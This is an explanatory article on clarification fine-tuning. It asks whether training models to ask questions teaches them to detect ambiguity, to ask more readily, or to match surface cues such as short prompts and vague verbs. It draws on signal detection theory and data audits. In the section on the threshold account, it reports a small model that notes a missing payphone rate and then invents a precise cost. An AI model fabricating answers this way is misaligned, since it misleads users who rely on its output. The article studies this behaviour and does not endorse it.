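# Does Training Language Models to Ask for Clarification Teach Them to Detect Ambiguity?

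## How models are trained to ask, and three things they might learn

When a request leaves something out, a language model, the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT, can guess what is missing and answer, or it can ask. Most models guess. Several research groups have tried to change that through clarification fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples in which it asks a question when a request is unclear and answers when the request is clear. The models ask more often afterwards, but it is harder to say what they have learned, because the unclear requests in the training data were usually clear ones that had been deliberately made unclear, mostly by another language model.

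### Two ways for a request to be unclear

An ambiguous request has two or more reasonable readings that call for different answers. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) gives the example "capital of Georgia", which is Tbilisi if the user means the country and Atlanta if the user means the American state. An underspecified request leaves out information needed to fulfil it. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "Recommend a laptop", which has one obvious reading but can't be answered well without knowing the user's budget and roughly what the laptop is for.

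Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, argue that missing information is harder to notice than ambiguity. Their reasons are that an ambiguous request contains its competing readings in its words, whereas nothing in the words indicates a missing fact, and users rarely know what the model lacks. The claim about ambiguous requests seems only partly right, since a reader can't tell from the words "capital of Georgia" that there are two Georgias without already knowing it. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* therefore separates ambiguity that shows in the wording, such as broken syntax, from ambiguity that a reader needs outside knowledge to recognize.

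Missing information can be divided in much the same way. *ClarifyCoder* (Wu, Khaku and colleagues, 2025), a study of programming models, discusses a task that asks for a list "with elements incremented by a number". The sentence is grammatical, and a reader has to think about the task to notice that it never gives the number. Another example breaks off mid-clause, after the words "two distinct elements in the list that", which a grammar checker could flag.

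Papers also use the terms "ambiguity" and "underspecification" loosely. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) classifies words with several meanings as underspecification, while Wu and colleagues define every incomplete programming problem as ambiguous, since a missing requirement always leaves several programs that fit.

Abstention is closely related to asking for clarification. A model abstains when it declines to answer a question because nobody can answer it as posed. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) defines abstention as refusal to answer a query, including hedged and partial refusals. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test on unanswerable questions, also counts replies that point out the problem with the question. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) uses a math problem about the cost of a thirty-six-minute payphone call. The rate drops to twenty cents a minute after the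 sixteenth minute, but the problem never gives the rate before that. A model could say that it cannot work out the cost, or it could ask for the opening rate. Both replies depend on noticing that the rate is missing, so experiments on abstention are also relevant to asking.

### Why models answer anyway

Developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant mainly through two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example responses word by word. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a version in which a second model scores responses by predicting which ones human raters would prefer.

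Both kinds of training can discourage models from asking. Wu and colleagues observe that instruction datasets are built on the assumption that instructions are always precise enough, so a model trained on them rarely sees a question as the right reply. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that raters undervalue questions because they don't see the turns that follow. If a user asks about "football", for example, one reply might silently pick a meaning and answer in full, while another asks which game the user has in mind. The rater compares the two replies before the question has led to a better answer.

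*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) reports that in UltraFeedback, a dataset of paired responses for preference training, 13.77% of the preferred responses contain a question, compared with 18.35% of the rejected ones. These figures include questions of every kind, so they are a rough guide to clarifying questions. The researchers also trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on these preferences. The longer the model trained, the less its clarifying questions coincided with those of human speakers, with a correlation of −0.78. Supervised fine-tuning alone had no measurable effect.

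A further pressure on reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they reply, is that their training rewards correct final answers to solvable problems. Li and Gu think this gives the models a habit of committing to an answer, however uncertain it is. In a sample of 5,000 queries to a commercial assistant, over half lacked critical information, and the models that Zhang, Bao and colleagues tested asked about fewer than 11% of those.

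A simple way to get a model to ask for clarification is to instruct it to ask when necessary. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models given this instruction either asked on every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. This is why researchers are interested in training models to ask.

None of these pressures depends on whether the model detects that information is missing. A model that detected the missing payphone rate would still have learned to produce a dollar figure.

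### The usual recipe

Natural examples of good clarification are scarce. HumanEvalComm, a human-made collection for programming, has 164, which Wu and colleagues judged too few to train on. Researchers can make more by removing a piece of information from a clear request. Because they know exactly what they removed, they know that the model should ask and what it should ask for.

The work begins with clear requests. Wu and colleagues took 10,000 programming problems, and Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, took real bug reports from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The next step is to mark the pieces of information in each request. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, describe this step in the most detail, although they build test tasks for agents rather than training data. A language model cuts each task description into segments and sorts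 them into goals, constraints, inputs and context. It also estimates whether losing a segment would make the task fail and whether an agent could guess it from the rest. Segments that are vital and hard to guess are the first candidates for removal.

Pu and colleagues then degrade the prompt by deleting a segment or replacing it with something vague ("the file") or generic ("appropriate format"). Agents given a vague reference often made a confident wrong assumption, whereas a deletion may leave a gap that the agent can recognise. But a deletion can also leave a clear request for something else. For example, removing the age range from a request to find all users between 18 and 34 leaves a request to find all users. Pu and colleagues run agents on every candidate and discard such cases. Without this kind of filter, a training set would contain requests labelled "ask" that have nothing missing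 from the reader's point of view.

Each training example also needs a question that would recover the missing information. Wu and colleagues showed Google's Gemini model both versions of a problem and told it to write the question as if it had seen only the incomplete one. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared the incomplete report with the full one, turned each gap into a question, and discarded questions that named things found only in the full report, because the model being trained would not know about them.

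Last, researchers mix the degraded prompts with clear requests, so that the model also sees cases where it should just answer, and fine-tune it on the mixture. Wu and colleagues had 29,896 altered problems and varied the ratio of altered to original problems. Others add reinforcement learning afterwards. *Reasoning While Asking* (2026) uses supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to ask questions in the middle of its reasoning, then reinforcement learning to train it to ask only when necessary.

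Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained their model on 3,000 examples in a supervised stage and 1,000 in a reinforcement learning stage, and examined it between the two. The model frequently asked about details that the bug report already gave, and it relied on generic question templates. It had learned what a clarifying question looks like, but not how to reliably identify what a particular report was missing. The reinforcement learning stage penalised both faults.

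### How VagueBench makes a request vague

Zhang, Bao and colleagues applied the recipe to everyday requests to build a dataset called VagueBench. They started with over 100,000 queries to a commercial assistant and kept 4,930 that were complete on their own. On average, each query states 1.36 goals and 4.63 details.

Zhang and colleagues identify four kinds of wording that make a request clear. Two specify what to do: a precise verb ("summarize") and a phrase that frames the sentence as a request ("Help me"). The other two specify how to do it: words that set the output's format ("five bullet points") and words that limit the scope ("focusing on the economic implications"). An "intent-vague" version makes the wording about what to do vague but keeps every detail. A "fully-vague" version makes that wording vague too and removes most of the details, typically leaving a phrase of 5 to 10 tokens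 (a token is a word or a piece of one). Zhang and colleagues give the following example.

| Version | Wording | Words | Nouns | Main verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear original | "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications" | 14 | 4 | summarize |
| Intent-vague | "Work on this article, five bullet points, focusing on the economic implications" | 12 | 4 | work on |
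| Fully-vague | "Help me work on this article" | 6 | 1 | work on |

The altered versions do lose information. Across the dataset, the intent-vague versions keep 77.0% of the marked pieces and the fully-vague ones keep 18.7%. But their wording changes in other ways too. In the example, the fully-vague request is less than half as long as the original and has lost three of its four nouns, and both altered versions replace a precise verb with a vague one. The tone also changes by design, because the model that wrote the fully-vague versions was instructed to make them read like "casual, partially-typed user input". Features like these are surface cues: features of the wording that go with unclear requests in a dataset but aren't what makes them unclear.

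A model might learn to ask a question whenever the main verb is something like "work on" or "process", and to answer otherwise. This rule sorts all three versions correctly without any knowledge of articles or summaries. The dataset does little to rule it out, because both kinds of vague version blur the verb. "Recommend a laptop", the standard example of a missing detail, has a precise verb but no budget. No opening request in the dataset has that form, though a training dialogue can reach it later, once the simulated user has revealed the goal. Short, clear requests are probably rare too, because the filter drops queries too sparse to degrade. "Who wrote Hamlet?", for example, needs no clarification but has hardly any details to remove.

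Zhang and colleagues checked that people find the vague versions unclear. Two graduate students judged 100 of them and said that a question was warranted for at least 96% of the intent-vague requests and all of the fully-vague ones. However, the students could see the complete request while judging. Someone who saw only "Work on this article, five bullet points, focusing on the economic implications" would quite likely write a five-point summary, and would be right to do so. The check shows that information was missing, but not that a reader without the original would notice. For requests like this one, the vague verb "work on" may be most of the difference between requests to ask about and requests to answer.

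### Three accounts of what the training teaches

On the detection account, fine-tuning teaches the model to recognise missing information that it could not recognise before. Wu and colleagues argue that training only on complete problems puts a model at a disadvantage in recognising incomplete ones, and that training on incomplete examples makes up for this. Models do have room to improve. In logic problems that lacked two necessary facts, Huang and colleagues found that models underestimated the amount missing about four times as often as they overestimated it. The model trained by Vijayvargiya and colleagues still struggled when spotting the gap required a deep understanding of the code, so any improvement in detection from their training was limited.

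On the threshold account, the model already recognises the gap, and fine-tuning makes it more likely to act on that recognition. The payphone problem best illustrates this view. Qwen3-4B, a small open reasoning model, routinely writes in its chain of thought that the problem never gives the opening rate, then makes one up and reports a precise cost. Even when it had explicitly identified a missing premise, it fabricated an answer more than 40% of the time. Li and Gu conclude that their training "does not teach premise detection from scratch" but connects an existing recognition to the decision whether to answer. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) makes the same general claim in its subtitle, that models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask. Zhang and colleagues also call the ability to ask "suppressed rather than absent", because a single encouraging prompt made an untrained model ask far more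 often. But the same prompt made the model ask about complete requests nearly as often, which weakens their inference.

On the cue-matching account, fine-tuning teaches the model to ask when it meets the surface cues of its training data. No research group intends this result, but the data could allow it. Training moves a model toward whatever separates the "ask" examples from the "answer" examples, and if length and verb choice are enough to separate them, nothing in the training signal favours learning to detect missing information, which is harder. The half-trained model that asked about details already in the bug report looks like an example, although a model with a weak but real ability to detect missing information might make the same mistakes.

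Surface cues do have some value, because scrappy requests often lack something. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* used rules of thumb to pick out 124,000 suspicious queries from a log of 10.4 million. Of the 6,336 that were reviewed, 1,511, or about one in four, were ambiguous in their wording. That rate is useful for finding ambiguous queries, but an assistant would be tiresome if only one in four of its clarifying questions were needed.

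All three can be true at once, to different degrees. A model might have learned before fine-tuning that a laptop recommendation needs a budget, but been too quick to answer without one. The same model might learn from fine-tuning that a bug report needs an error message, and also pick up a habit of asking for clarification whenever a request is under eight words. The mix could well differ by subject.

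Which of these an agent has learned determines whether people can leave it to decide when to ask. Given a long, fluent instruction that leaves out one essential detail, an agent that recognises gaps will stop to ask, while one that reacts to short instructions and vague verbs will carry it out. If training has only lowered the threshold for asking, the agent will ask more often about gaps it could already recognise and still miss the rest.

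## What each account predicts

All three accounts predict that a model will ask more questions after clarification fine-tuning, so counting its questions can't show which account is right. The accounts differ on which requests will prompt the extra questions. To test this, researchers have to separate a model's ability to distinguish unclear requests from clear ones and its general readiness to ask. Psychologists have had a method for measuring the two separately for decades.

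### Telling recognition from readiness

Signal detection theory describes an observer who must answer yes or no from uncertain evidence. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of judging from a scowl whether someone is angry. Some angry people barely scowl, and some calm people scowl when they concentrate, so the observer has to choose how strong a scowl must be before answering "angry". Similarly, each request gives an assistant some evidence that something is missing. Unclear requests give more on average than clear ones, but the two groups overlap, and the assistant asks whenever the evidence passes a threshold.

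Two shares summarize its behavior. The hit rate, H, is the share of unclear requests on which it asks, and the false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of clear requests on which it asks. From these come sensitivity, d′, and the threshold or criterion, c:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½(z(H) + z(FA))

The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.5) is 0. About 84% lies below one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. If the evidence from clear and unclear requests forms two bell curves of equal width, d′ is the distance between their centers. A d′ of 0 means the model asks equally often on both kinds of request, and a d′ of 3 means it hardly ever confuses them. The criterion c is how far the threshold for asking lies above the midpoint between the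 two curves, so it is negative when the model leans toward asking.

A single accuracy figure mixes the two. Here are three invented models, tested on equal numbers of unclear and clear requests:

| Model | Asks on unclear | Asks on clear | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10% | 65% | 1.03 | +0.77 |
| B | 90% | 60% | 65% | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| C | 65% | 35% | 65% | 0.77 | 0 |

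A and B recognize unclear requests equally well, but A is too reluctant to ask and B is too eager. Either would reach about 70% if its threshold moved to the midpoint. C's threshold is already at the midpoint, so C can improve only by recognizing unclear requests better. Real models show the same pattern as A and B. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that score 0.65 and 0.64 on a test of when to use a tool, though one rarely uses it and the other uses it most of the time.

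The formulas are unreliable for models that almost never ask questions, which includes most models before fine-tuning. Suppose a model asks about 2 of 200 unclear requests and none of 200 clear ones. Because z(0) is infinite, researchers usually add 0.5 to each count of questions and 1 to each total of requests, which gives a d′ of 0.57. A single question about a clear request would lower it to 0.19. To claim that fine-tuning raised d′ or left it unchanged, researchers therefore also need many questions from the model before fine-tuning, which they could perhaps get by prompting it to ask more freely.

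The calculated d′ can also be misleading when the two curves have unequal spreads. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) fitted signal detection theory to three small models answering factual questions. In all 42 conditions, the evidence for correct answers was more spread out than the evidence for wrong ones. Clarification may be different, but if the evidence from unclear requests were 1.5 times as spread out as the evidence from clear ones, lowering the threshold by one standard deviation of the clear requests would reduce the calculated d′ by 0.33 without any change in what the model recognizes. Small shifts in d′ are therefore weak evidence for any of the accounts.

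The detection account predicts that fine-tuning raises d′, while the threshold account predicts that it lowers c and leaves d′ unchanged. The cue-matching account predicts that d′ rises wherever the cue correlates with the label, including on test data made the same way as the training data.

In a looser version of the threshold account, training creates the connection Li and Gu describe between recognizing a gap and deciding whether to answer. If what the model recognized had not previously affected whether it asked, that connection would raise the d′ of its behavior, just as new detection would. Something like this happens in other tasks. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested whether models could judge the truth of negated statements. Simple classifiers could determine the truth almost perfectly from every model's internal activations, but several base models (models that have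 had only the initial text-prediction training) answered poorly until they were trained further. Behavior alone can't show whether training taught a model to detect ambiguity or connected its existing recognition to its decision to ask.

### Why training can settle on a cue

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that works on data like the training data but fails elsewhere. In its simplest example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network learns the positions, so it classifies new pictures with the same layout correctly but does no better than chance once the shapes move. Position and shape both predict the label in the original layout, so training did not favor shape, and a test with that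 layout could not have exposed the problem.

The same can happen with requests. Suppose that in a manufactured dataset 90% of the unclear prompts are short and only 5% of the clear ones are, with equal numbers of each. Fine-tuning adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the right response. A model with no information has an average loss of 1 bit on the decision to ask or answer. Knowing only whether the prompt is short reduces the loss to 0.38 bits. If vague verbs form a second cue, equally good and independent of length, using both cues reduces it to 0.18 bits. A perfect detector of missing information would remove the rest, but two cues that simple counting can detect already provide more than four-fifths of the possible reduction in loss.

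A large network doesn't have to learn real detection to fit the remaining exceptions either, since it can memorize them. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained an image model to tell waterbirds from landbirds, using pictures that mostly showed the birds against matching backgrounds. Of 4,795 training pictures, only 56 showed a waterbird on land. The model classified every group of training pictures correctly, including those 56. On new pictures, its accuracy averaged 97.3% but was only 60.0% in its worst group.

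A network may even rely on a cue that predicts the label less well than the real feature does. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it. The researchers built artificial data in which the intended feature predicted the label correctly 90% of the time and the shortcut did so less often, then made the shortcut's signal stronger. When the signal was strong enough, networks relied on the shortcut more than on the better predictor. This bias was largely absent in linear models and greater in deeper networks. A prompt's length is presumably much easier to extract than the absence of a budget.

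The best evidence against this worry comes from experiments on language models. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa, an early language model, on sentences that fitted two rules at once. In one task, every positive example had its main verb in the "-ing" form and also contained the word "the"; in others, the surface rule was sentence length. They then tested the models on sentences where the two rules gave different answers. Versions first trained on little text could represent the grammatical feature but mostly followed the surface rule. The standard version, trained on about 30 billion words, followed the grammatical rule fairly regularly, and needed few or no counterexamples in its fine-tuning data to do so reliably. Counterexamples never made up more than 1% of that data. In the invented dataset above, length gives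 the wrong answer in 7.5% of cases, and today's models are trained on far more than 30 billion words, so perhaps they would ignore length. But spotting an "-ing" verb is much easier than noticing that a bug report lacks the one detail a programmer needs.

Fine-tuning may undo good behavior learned earlier in training. In image experiments, *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) found that a model's early resistance to a shortcut could disappear quickly once fine-tuning data rewarded the shortcut. Reinforcement learning, which some clarification recipes add as a second stage, does not obviously prevent this. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) describes models trained by reinforcement learning to rate image quality while a cue in the prompt correlated with the correct rating. When the researchers reversed the cue, all of these models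 did worse than a control trained with the cue assigned independently of the rating. Even when the cue was an arbitrary label, A or B, it had some effect.

Clarification data favors real learning in one way. The example responses are questions about particular gaps, so a model has to work out what is missing to predict their wording. But this applies only once the response is already a question, so a model could learn to name the gap when it asks and still decide whether to ask based on the length of the request.

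### A model that asks only when the prompt is short

In the extreme case, a model asks for clarification if and only if the prompt is short. On the manufactured data, its hit rate is 90% and its false-alarm rate is 5%, so d′ = 1.28 − (−1.64), or about 2.9. Its accuracy is 92.5%. By these measures, it would look like an excellent detector of ambiguity.

If 40% of unclear natural requests and 35% of clear ones are short, the same rule gives d′ = −0.25 − (−0.39), or about 0.1. Its accuracy on equal numbers of each is 52.5%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

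The model follows exactly the same rule on both datasets, but its hit rate falls from 90% to 40%, its false alarms rise sevenfold, and the calculated c moves from +0.18 to +0.32. A researcher who recorded only hits would miss the rise in false alarms and might wrongly conclude that the model had become more reluctant to ask. A change in c between two datasets doesn't show greater reluctance either, since c moved here without any change in the rule.

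A fall in d′ on natural requests doesn't prove cue-matching, though. People may leave subtler gaps than a deletion does, and a model that really detects ambiguity would then do worse on them too. Distinguishing the two accounts requires a test in which the cue and the gap don't always occur together.

### Crossing length with clarity

The simplest way to separate length from ambiguity is to use short and long requests, with clear and unclear ones of each length. The table gives an example of each of the four kinds of request and the share of such requests on which four hypothetical models would ask for clarification. The untrained model has d′ = 1 and c = 1. In the other three, fine-tuning has lowered c to −0.5, raised d′ to 2 with c at 0, or replaced the model's judgment with the length rule.

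| Request | Type | Untrained | Lower threshold | Better detection | Length rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Recommend a laptop" | short, unclear | 31% | 84% | 84% | 100% |
| "Who wrote Hamlet?" | short, clear | 7% | 50% | 16% | 100% |
| "Write a polite email to my landlord, in two short paragraphs, asking for the repair to happen on a weekday afternoon" | long, unclear | 31% | 84% | 84% | 0% |
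| "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications" (article attached) | long, clear | 7% | 50% | 16% | 0% |

The request for an email to a landlord doesn't say what needs repair. A model that follows the length rule writes the email anyway but asks for clarification about the Hamlet request. A model with a lower threshold for asking and a model that is better at detecting ambiguity ask equally often about unclear requests. They differ only in how they respond to clear ones.

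The second and third rows matter most because the cue there points to the wrong response. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for auditing text classifiers, screens for shortcuts the same way, using examples where the cue is present but the label contradicts it. Ordinary test sets contain few such cases. A manufactured set of 1,000 unclear and 1,000 clear prompts with the proportions above would contain 100 long unclear prompts and 50 short clear ones. The length rule would get all 150 wrong and still score 92.5% overall.

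Real models will probably fall between these columns. Among requests of the same length, the difference in how often a model asks about unclear and clear ones shows how much it responds to missing information. Among equally clear requests, the difference between short and long ones shows how much it responds to length. A small effect of length isn't necessarily a fault, since length is a weak but real sign of missing information. A test also covers only the cues its designers thought of, so a model that passes a test for length could still be reacting to verbs.

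### When a question is worth its cost

An assistant that notices a gap still has to decide whether to ask about it. Let p be the probability that its best guess at the user's meaning is wrong, L the loss from acting on a wrong guess, and k the loss from asking a question, mostly the user's time and patience. The expected loss is pL if the assistant acts at once and k if it asks and the answer settles the matter. So it should ask when pL > k, or p > k/L. If k is 1 and the loss from a poor laptop recommendation is 4, the assistant should ask when its guess is more than 25% likely to be wrong. For deleting the wrong folder, with a loss of 100, the threshold drops to 1%.

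*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), by a different Dong and Hu, gives a more general version. The agent estimates how much an answer would raise the expected value of its best action, and asks only if that gain exceeds the penalty for asking. A question whose answer wouldn't change the action therefore has no value, however unsure the agent is. Asking whenever confidence falls below a fixed level doesn't account for this or for the stakes. In a guessing game that mixed animals, worth 1 point, with medical diagnoses, worth 10, the value-of-information method scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best fixed confidence level.

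An agent has less reason to ask when the answers it gets are unreliable. For a yes-or-no decision where an error carries a loss of 1, *CAPTURE* (2026) proves that an agent should ask when its chance of error exceeds the penalty for asking plus the chance that the answer to its question is wrong. An agent also has less reason to ask when users can easily correct it. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), users could correct an answer with little effort after seeing it, and the assistant often calculated that asking first had no advantage. A model that answers an ambiguous trivia question without asking may therefore be behaving sensibly, provided the user can simply reply "no, the other one".

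The rule also determines where the threshold in signal detection theory should sit. Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024), in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*, derive the criterion that earns the most reward. Applied to asking, it is

c* = [ln(share clear ÷ share unclear) + ln Q] ÷ d′

where ln is the natural logarithm and Q is what an assistant saves by not asking on a clear request, divided by what it gains by asking on an unclear one. If guessing on an unclear request loses M on average, then Q = k/(M − k). Higher stakes mean a larger M, a smaller Q and a lower criterion. The value of d′ depends only on how well the evidence separates the two kinds of request, so changing the stakes should leave it alone.

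Suppose d′ is 2 and half of all requests are unclear. When M is twice the penalty for asking a question, c* is 0, and the assistant should ask on 84% of unclear requests and 16% of clear ones. If M is ten times larger, c* falls to −1.47, and the assistant should ask on 99% of unclear requests and 68% of clear ones. That would be infuriating, but it is the right policy when M is this large and the assistant can't tell the two apart any better. At this larger M, an assistant with a d′ of 4 would need to ask on only about 10% of clear requests.

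A model trained on equal numbers of clear and unclear requests may also learn a threshold that suits that mix. If only one in ten requests is unclear in use, the best criterion for a d′ of 2 is 1.1 higher, and a model that keeps its training threshold will over-ask even if it detects ambiguity well. Over-asking in practice therefore does not prove that a model is matching cues.

A further test is to keep the requests the same and change the stated stakes. If a model tracks its own uncertainty and weighs it against the stakes, c should fall as the stakes rise, and d′ should stay the same. A model that matches cues should behave the same whatever the stakes, unless the words describing them act as a cue.

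Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, shows that the wording of a prompt can greatly change how often a model abstains. Moon told small open models that a correct answer scored 1, a wrong one 0, and an abstention t, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right was above t. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, some models declined a question at a low t and then answered it at a higher one, which is inconsistent with the rule. If the stakes and the reply instructions had been changed together, these models would have appeared to weigh risk. Moon notes that four larger commercial models in an earlier study did abstain more as t rose, though they still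 lost points by answering too often.

A model that ignores stakes might still detect ambiguity well. It could recognize every missing detail but apply the same threshold to all of them, particularly if its fine-tuning data never varied the stakes. So sensitivity to stakes is stronger evidence for the detection and threshold accounts than insensitivity is against them.

### The predictions side by side

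A stricter version of the four-cell test uses minimal pairs, which are requests that differ only in whether one needed piece of information is present. Deleting that information would also shorten the request, so it is safer to replace it with something irrelevant. For example, a model can act on "Remind me to call the dentist at noon," but "Remind me to call the dentist about Noah" is missing a time. Both have eight words and the same verb, so a pure cue matcher treats them alike. A model with a lower threshold asks more often about both, while a model with better detection asks more often only about the second.

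Probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, test what information the model represents, whether or not it acts on that information. If fine-tuning teaches detection, a probe should detect that information is missing more accurately after fine-tuning than before. If the model could already recognize missing information, the probe should do well even before fine-tuning. That result would also fit cue-matching, because Warstadt and colleagues found that a model can represent the right feature and still follow a surface rule.

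The table below compares the three accounts in their pure forms. Except in the last row, changes are from before fine-tuning to after it. The looser version of the threshold account, in which training links asking to something the model already recognized, makes the same predictions as the detection account in every row except the one on probes.

| Test | Detection | Threshold | Cue-matching | Accounts that predict the same |
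|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data made the same way | d′ rises | d′ unchanged, c falls | d′ rises | Detection and cue-matching |
| Natural requests | d′ rises, perhaps by less | d′ unchanged, c falls | d′ near zero if the cue is uninformative there | Threshold and cue-matching, if d′ was near zero to begin with |
| Minimal pairs matched for length and verb | d′ rises | d′ unchanged, more asking on both requests | d′ near zero, equal asking on both requests | Threshold and cue-matching, if d′ was near zero to begin with |
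| Probes for missing information | Accuracy rises | Accuracy already high, and unchanged | No rise needed, whatever the starting level | Threshold and cue-matching, if the probe did well before training |
| Higher stated stakes, same requests | c falls if the model weighs stakes, d′ unchanged | c falls if the model weighs stakes, d′ unchanged | No change, unless the new wording acts as a cue | Detection and threshold |

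## Audits of the data: how much the wording alone gives away

A model can learn only the surface cues that its training data contains. Researchers can check for these cues before fine-tuning by training a surface-only baseline, a simple classifier that predicts whether a request is labeled "clear" or "unclear" from features such as length or word counts. If the baseline predicts the labels well, a fine-tuned model could also do so without detecting missing information.

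### How an audit works

The auditor first picks features that reveal little about whether a request is missing anything, such as its word count or whether it has a question mark. The auditor then splits the data into training and test sets, keeping the clear and degraded versions of each request in the same set so that the classifier never trains on a near copy of a test request. Logistic regression, which adds up the features with learned weights, is usually enough for the classifier.

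The auditor then compares three accuracies on the test part: B for the surface-only baseline, C for always guessing the more common label, and F for the full fine-tuned model. The share of the model's advantage over chance that the chosen features could supply is

(B − C) ÷ (F − C)

If the labels are evenly split, the baseline scores 80% and the model scores 95%, the share is (80 − 50) ÷ (95 − 50), or two-thirds. When the share is close to 1, a high score on this data can't show whether the model detects ambiguity or matches cues. Even a share close to 0 rules out only the features available to the baseline.

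### Earlier audits

The method comes from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. In 2018, groups led by Suchin Gururangan and Adam Poliak trained classifiers that saw only the second sentence. The classifiers scored well above chance, even though the right answer depends on both sentences. Crowd workers had written many of the second sentences to fit a given label, and the classifiers could predict the label from the workers' choice of words.

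In reading comprehension, a model gets a passage and a question, and should decline to answer if the passage doesn't contain the answer. *Know What You Don't Know* (2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, for which crowd workers wrote unanswerable questions that resembled answerable ones. In *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020), a model given only the question reached 63% accuracy on SQuAD 2.0, compared with almost 95% for a model also given the passage. If half the questions were unanswerable, chance accuracy would be 50%, and wording alone could account for 13 of the about 45 points the second model gained over chance.

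On Natural Questions and TyDi QA, two collections of questions from people who wanted to know the answer, the question alone was enough to score over 70%. The comparison is loose because the shares of unanswerable questions may differ, but natural data clearly contains cues too. Some of them reflect a real defect in the question, as when it begins "which of the following" but lists no options.

A dataset's wording can give away only a modest amount on average and still contain a strong cue. *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* (2020) tested models on negated questions. Models trained on other datasets ignored the negation and gave the original answer 48% to 94% of the time, while a model trained on SQuAD did so only 2% of the time. The SQuAD model could have learned to decline whenever it saw "n't" or "never", without understanding negation, because 85% of the SQuAD questions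 containing "n't" and 89% of those containing "never" are unanswerable. *Explainable Semantic Text Relations* (2025) mentions another giveaway in SQuAD 2.0, "entity salad" questions that jumble names together.

Clarification data is harder to audit than data for the older tasks. In those tasks, an auditor could hide the sentence or passage that determines the answer, so any success above chance had to come from cues. An auditor can't do this with a request like "Recommend a laptop", because its words are also the evidence that the budget is missing. A word-counting classifier that learned to look for a price would have learned part of the real skill, so length is a safer feature to use in an audit. Language models, rather than crowd workers, now write most degraded prompts, often by following one instruction thousands of times, and their wording may be more regular than a crowd's.

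### Missing baselines for clarification data

Very few surface-only baselines seem to exist for clarification data, even for AmbigQA and CLAMBER, two widely used collections. This makes high scores on these collections hard to interpret, because nobody knows how well a baseline that only counts words would score.

AmbigQA contains questions that people typed into a search engine. Annotators marked the ambiguous ones and rewrote each as several specific questions. *Knowing but Not Showing* uses 575 ambiguous questions with 2,460 rewrites, about 4.3 for each. A rewrite of "When did the Simpsons first air on television?" has to specify either the animated short of 1987 or the prime-time show of 1989, and that usually takes extra words. Researchers who use the rewrites as their clear class therefore probably make length a cue to which questions are clear. They could avoid this by using the original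 questions that annotators judged clear.

In *TIPS*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on 5,921 pairs from AmbigQA, each containing clear and ambiguous versions of the same question. They treated a model's activations for a question's tokens as a cloud of points, then measured how the points join into one cluster as the permitted distance between neighbors grows. One measurement, the share of the total joining distance that comes from the five largest joins, depends partly on the question's length. A question with T tokens has T − 1 joins, so if all the joins were equal, the share would be 5 ÷ (T − 1), which is 56% for 10 tokens and 26% for 20.

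Jiang and colleagues' classifier scored between 78.0% and 79.3% on macro-F1, an average over the two classes, for all eight models, which ranged from 8 to 70 billion parameters. Length hardly varies between models, so a score based mostly on length would be about this stable, but so would a score based on ambiguity if all eight models represent it equally well. Comparing the classifier with a word count would help to tell these explanations apart, but Jiang and colleagues compared it only with a classifier on selected neurons and several ways of prompting.

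Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, report even higher accuracy, from 91% to 97%, for probes on AmbigQA and SituatedQA. Their ambiguous questions lack context, such as a time or place, that the clear ones supply. Looking for dates and place names might therefore be enough to tell many of the clear questions from the ambiguous ones. The three published methods they used for comparison don't include such a check.

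CLAMBER has one class of clear requests and eight classes of problem requests. One of the eight consists of prompts whose worked examples create a conflict. Jiang and colleagues' classifier found essentially all of these prompts, whichever model supplied the activations, but correctly identified only 27% to 33% of the clear requests. Prompts with worked examples look quite different from one-line questions, so the classifier probably detected them by their format.

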